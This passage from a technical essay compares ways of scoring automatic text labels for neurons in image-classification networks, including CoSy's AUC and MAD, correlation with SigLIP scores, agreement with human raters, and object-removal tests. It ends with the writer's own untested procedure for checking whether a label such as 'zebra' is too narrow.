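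CoSy can't simply switch to correlation. It counts every generated picture as showing the concept and every control photograph as not showing it, although some of the controls do. A measure sensitive to missing labels would therefore wrongly give good labels lower scores. The paper accepts that AUC and MAD suit generated pictures for this reason, but warns against relying on them alone. It suggests combining them with a measure that detects narrow labels, or having another model estimate which real photographs show the concept. The second suggestion could bring a CLIP-like model back into the test.

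The paper also checked how well each measure separates correct labels from wrong ones when the right answer is known. A perfect measure would score 1. Correlation scored highest, at 0.877, compared with 0.757 for CoSy's AUC and 0.695 for MAD.

### Correlation with SigLIP's scores

Computing a correlation requires information about which images show the concept. The automatic scoring in *Linear Explanations*, called simulation with correlation scoring, uses SigLIP for this. It treats SigLIP's scores for the label as predictions of the neuron's activations and correlates them with the actual activations.

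This test can detect a label that is too narrow if SigLIP judges the images correctly. In the example with 1,000 striped images and 50 zebras, "stripes" has a correlation of 1 with the neuron, while "zebra" has a correlation of only 0.22.

But a small error in SigLIP can hide the problem. If SigLIP gives every striped image without a zebra a 10% probability of showing one, the correlation for "zebra" rises from 0.22 to 0.59. If the probability is 50%, the correlation rises to 0.98 (these are the writer's own calculations). The sanity checks can't detect this kind of error because they test the formula with correct records of what the images show, not with SigLIP's probabilities.

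So "zebra" passes CoSy because of the measure, and can pass the correlation test because of SigLIP. CLIP-Dissect doesn't use SigLIP to choose labels, which makes the test more independent. But SigLIP, like CLIP, was trained on images and captions from the web, so it may well have learned some of the same associations.

### The ranking depends on the test

Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods on six networks, using both kinds of test on the same labels. The last two columns are the writer's own averages, excluding the two transformers.

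| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation | AUC, ResNets only | Correlation, ResNets only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 | 0.95 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 | 0.89 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 | 0.84 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 | 0.83 | 0.058 |

CLIP-Dissect scores higher than Describe-and-Dissect on AUC but lower on correlation. This pattern holds in each of the six networks, so it is unlikely to be chance.

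Zaigrajew and colleagues found a bug in how Describe-and-Dissect's code crops images for transformers, which makes the method's results on those two networks unreliable. The gap in correlation is even larger on the ResNets alone, so the bug doesn't explain the reversal. On the ResNets, Describe-and-Dissect is level with LINE.

The breadth of the labels is a more likely explanation. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that Describe-and-Dissect tends to give very broad descriptions, such as "various perched creatures". CoSy hardly penalises a narrow label, but correlation gives a broad label a higher score than a narrow one when the neuron responds equally strongly to both. Another possible explanation is that SigLIP handles phrases better, since Describe-and-Dissect writes phrases where CLIP-Dissect gives single words. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation.

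LINE's high AUC may be inflated, because LINE uses SDXL to choose its labels and CoSy uses SDXL to test them. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, FLUX.1, its CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. Its correlation with SigLIP's scores hardly changed. Sharing a generator therefore seems to explain only part of LINE's lead on CoSy.

Even the same type of test can give different rankings. For the 2025 version of their crowdsourced study, Oikarinen and colleagues also scored labels with SigLIP on the ImageNet validation set. On an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.190 and Describe-and-Dissect 0.153. For the same kind of network and the corresponding layer, Zaigrajew and colleagues report 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.066 for Describe-and-Dissect. The two studies used different language models for Describe-and-Dissect, but that can't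 explain why CLIP-Dissect scored almost six times as high in the first study. They may have turned SigLIP's output into predictions differently, for example if one used probabilities and the other raw similarities. Correlations from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### Agreement with human raters

One reply to the worry about SigLIP is that the methods it scores highly also do well with human raters. Oikarinen and colleagues found this with their own raters and took it as a sign that SigLIP scoring is reliable. The table compares SigLIP's scores with the correlations based on the raters' answers alone.

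| Method | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-50, raters | ViT-B/16, SigLIP | ViT-B/16, raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

On the transformer, the two orders are identical, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. On the ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth place to second, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect is smaller than the standard error, so the raters' results don't clearly contradict SigLIP's.

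The agreement is good evidence that SigLIP's scores can separate strong methods from weak ones. The evidence isn't fully independent, though, because Oikarinen and colleagues used those scores to decide which methods to include and which images to show the raters. They corrected the results for the uneven choice of images, but with only 90 images per label, few would be images that SigLIP scored very low for the concept.

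SigLIP also seems to exaggerate the lead of the method that uses it. On the transformer, Linear Explanations beat CLIP-Dissect by 61% in SigLIP's scores but by only 23% in the raters' scores. On the ResNet-50, the leads were 27% and 19%.

Ranking methods by their average scores also reveals little about individual labels. If SigLIP wrongly approved "zebra" and similar labels for one neuron in twenty, the order of the methods would probably stay the same. SigLIP scoring is therefore more trustworthy for choosing a method than for judging a particular neuron's label.

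### Removing the named object from real photographs

A more direct test is to remove the object a label names from a real photograph and see whether the neuron's activation falls. Zaigrajew and colleagues did this for neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, using an image-editing model that removes the object and keeps the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the neurons with those labels almost to zero. For a neuron labelled "barometer", the activation fell but didn't disappear.

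The result doesn't depend on a similarity score between words and images, so CLIP's associations can't directly raise it. But the editing model has to interpret the label correctly. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that this model sometimes fails to remove the object or adds visible artefacts, so it may be unclear whether a poor result comes from the label or the editing.

Human annotations can replace the editing model. The following procedure is the writer's suggestion and is untested:

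1. Take photographs in which annotators have outlined the named object, such as those in ADE20K.
2. Fill the outlined area with the average colour of its surroundings and record how much the activation falls.
3. Fill an area of the same size and shape elsewhere in the photograph. If the activation falls just as much, the filled patch itself may be the cause.
4. Look through other photographs that activate the neuron strongly, and check whether the annotators marked the named object in them.

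The last step is needed to catch the "zebra" error. Covering a zebra also covers its stripes, so the label would pass the first three steps. Striped shirts and fences among the other photographs would show that the label is too narrow.

The procedure works only for things that annotators have outlined, but colours can be tested without annotation. To test whether a neuron labelled "underwater" really responds to blue, the user can shift the colours of underwater photographs from blue to red. If the activation disappears while the fish and divers are still visible, "underwater" is the wrong label.
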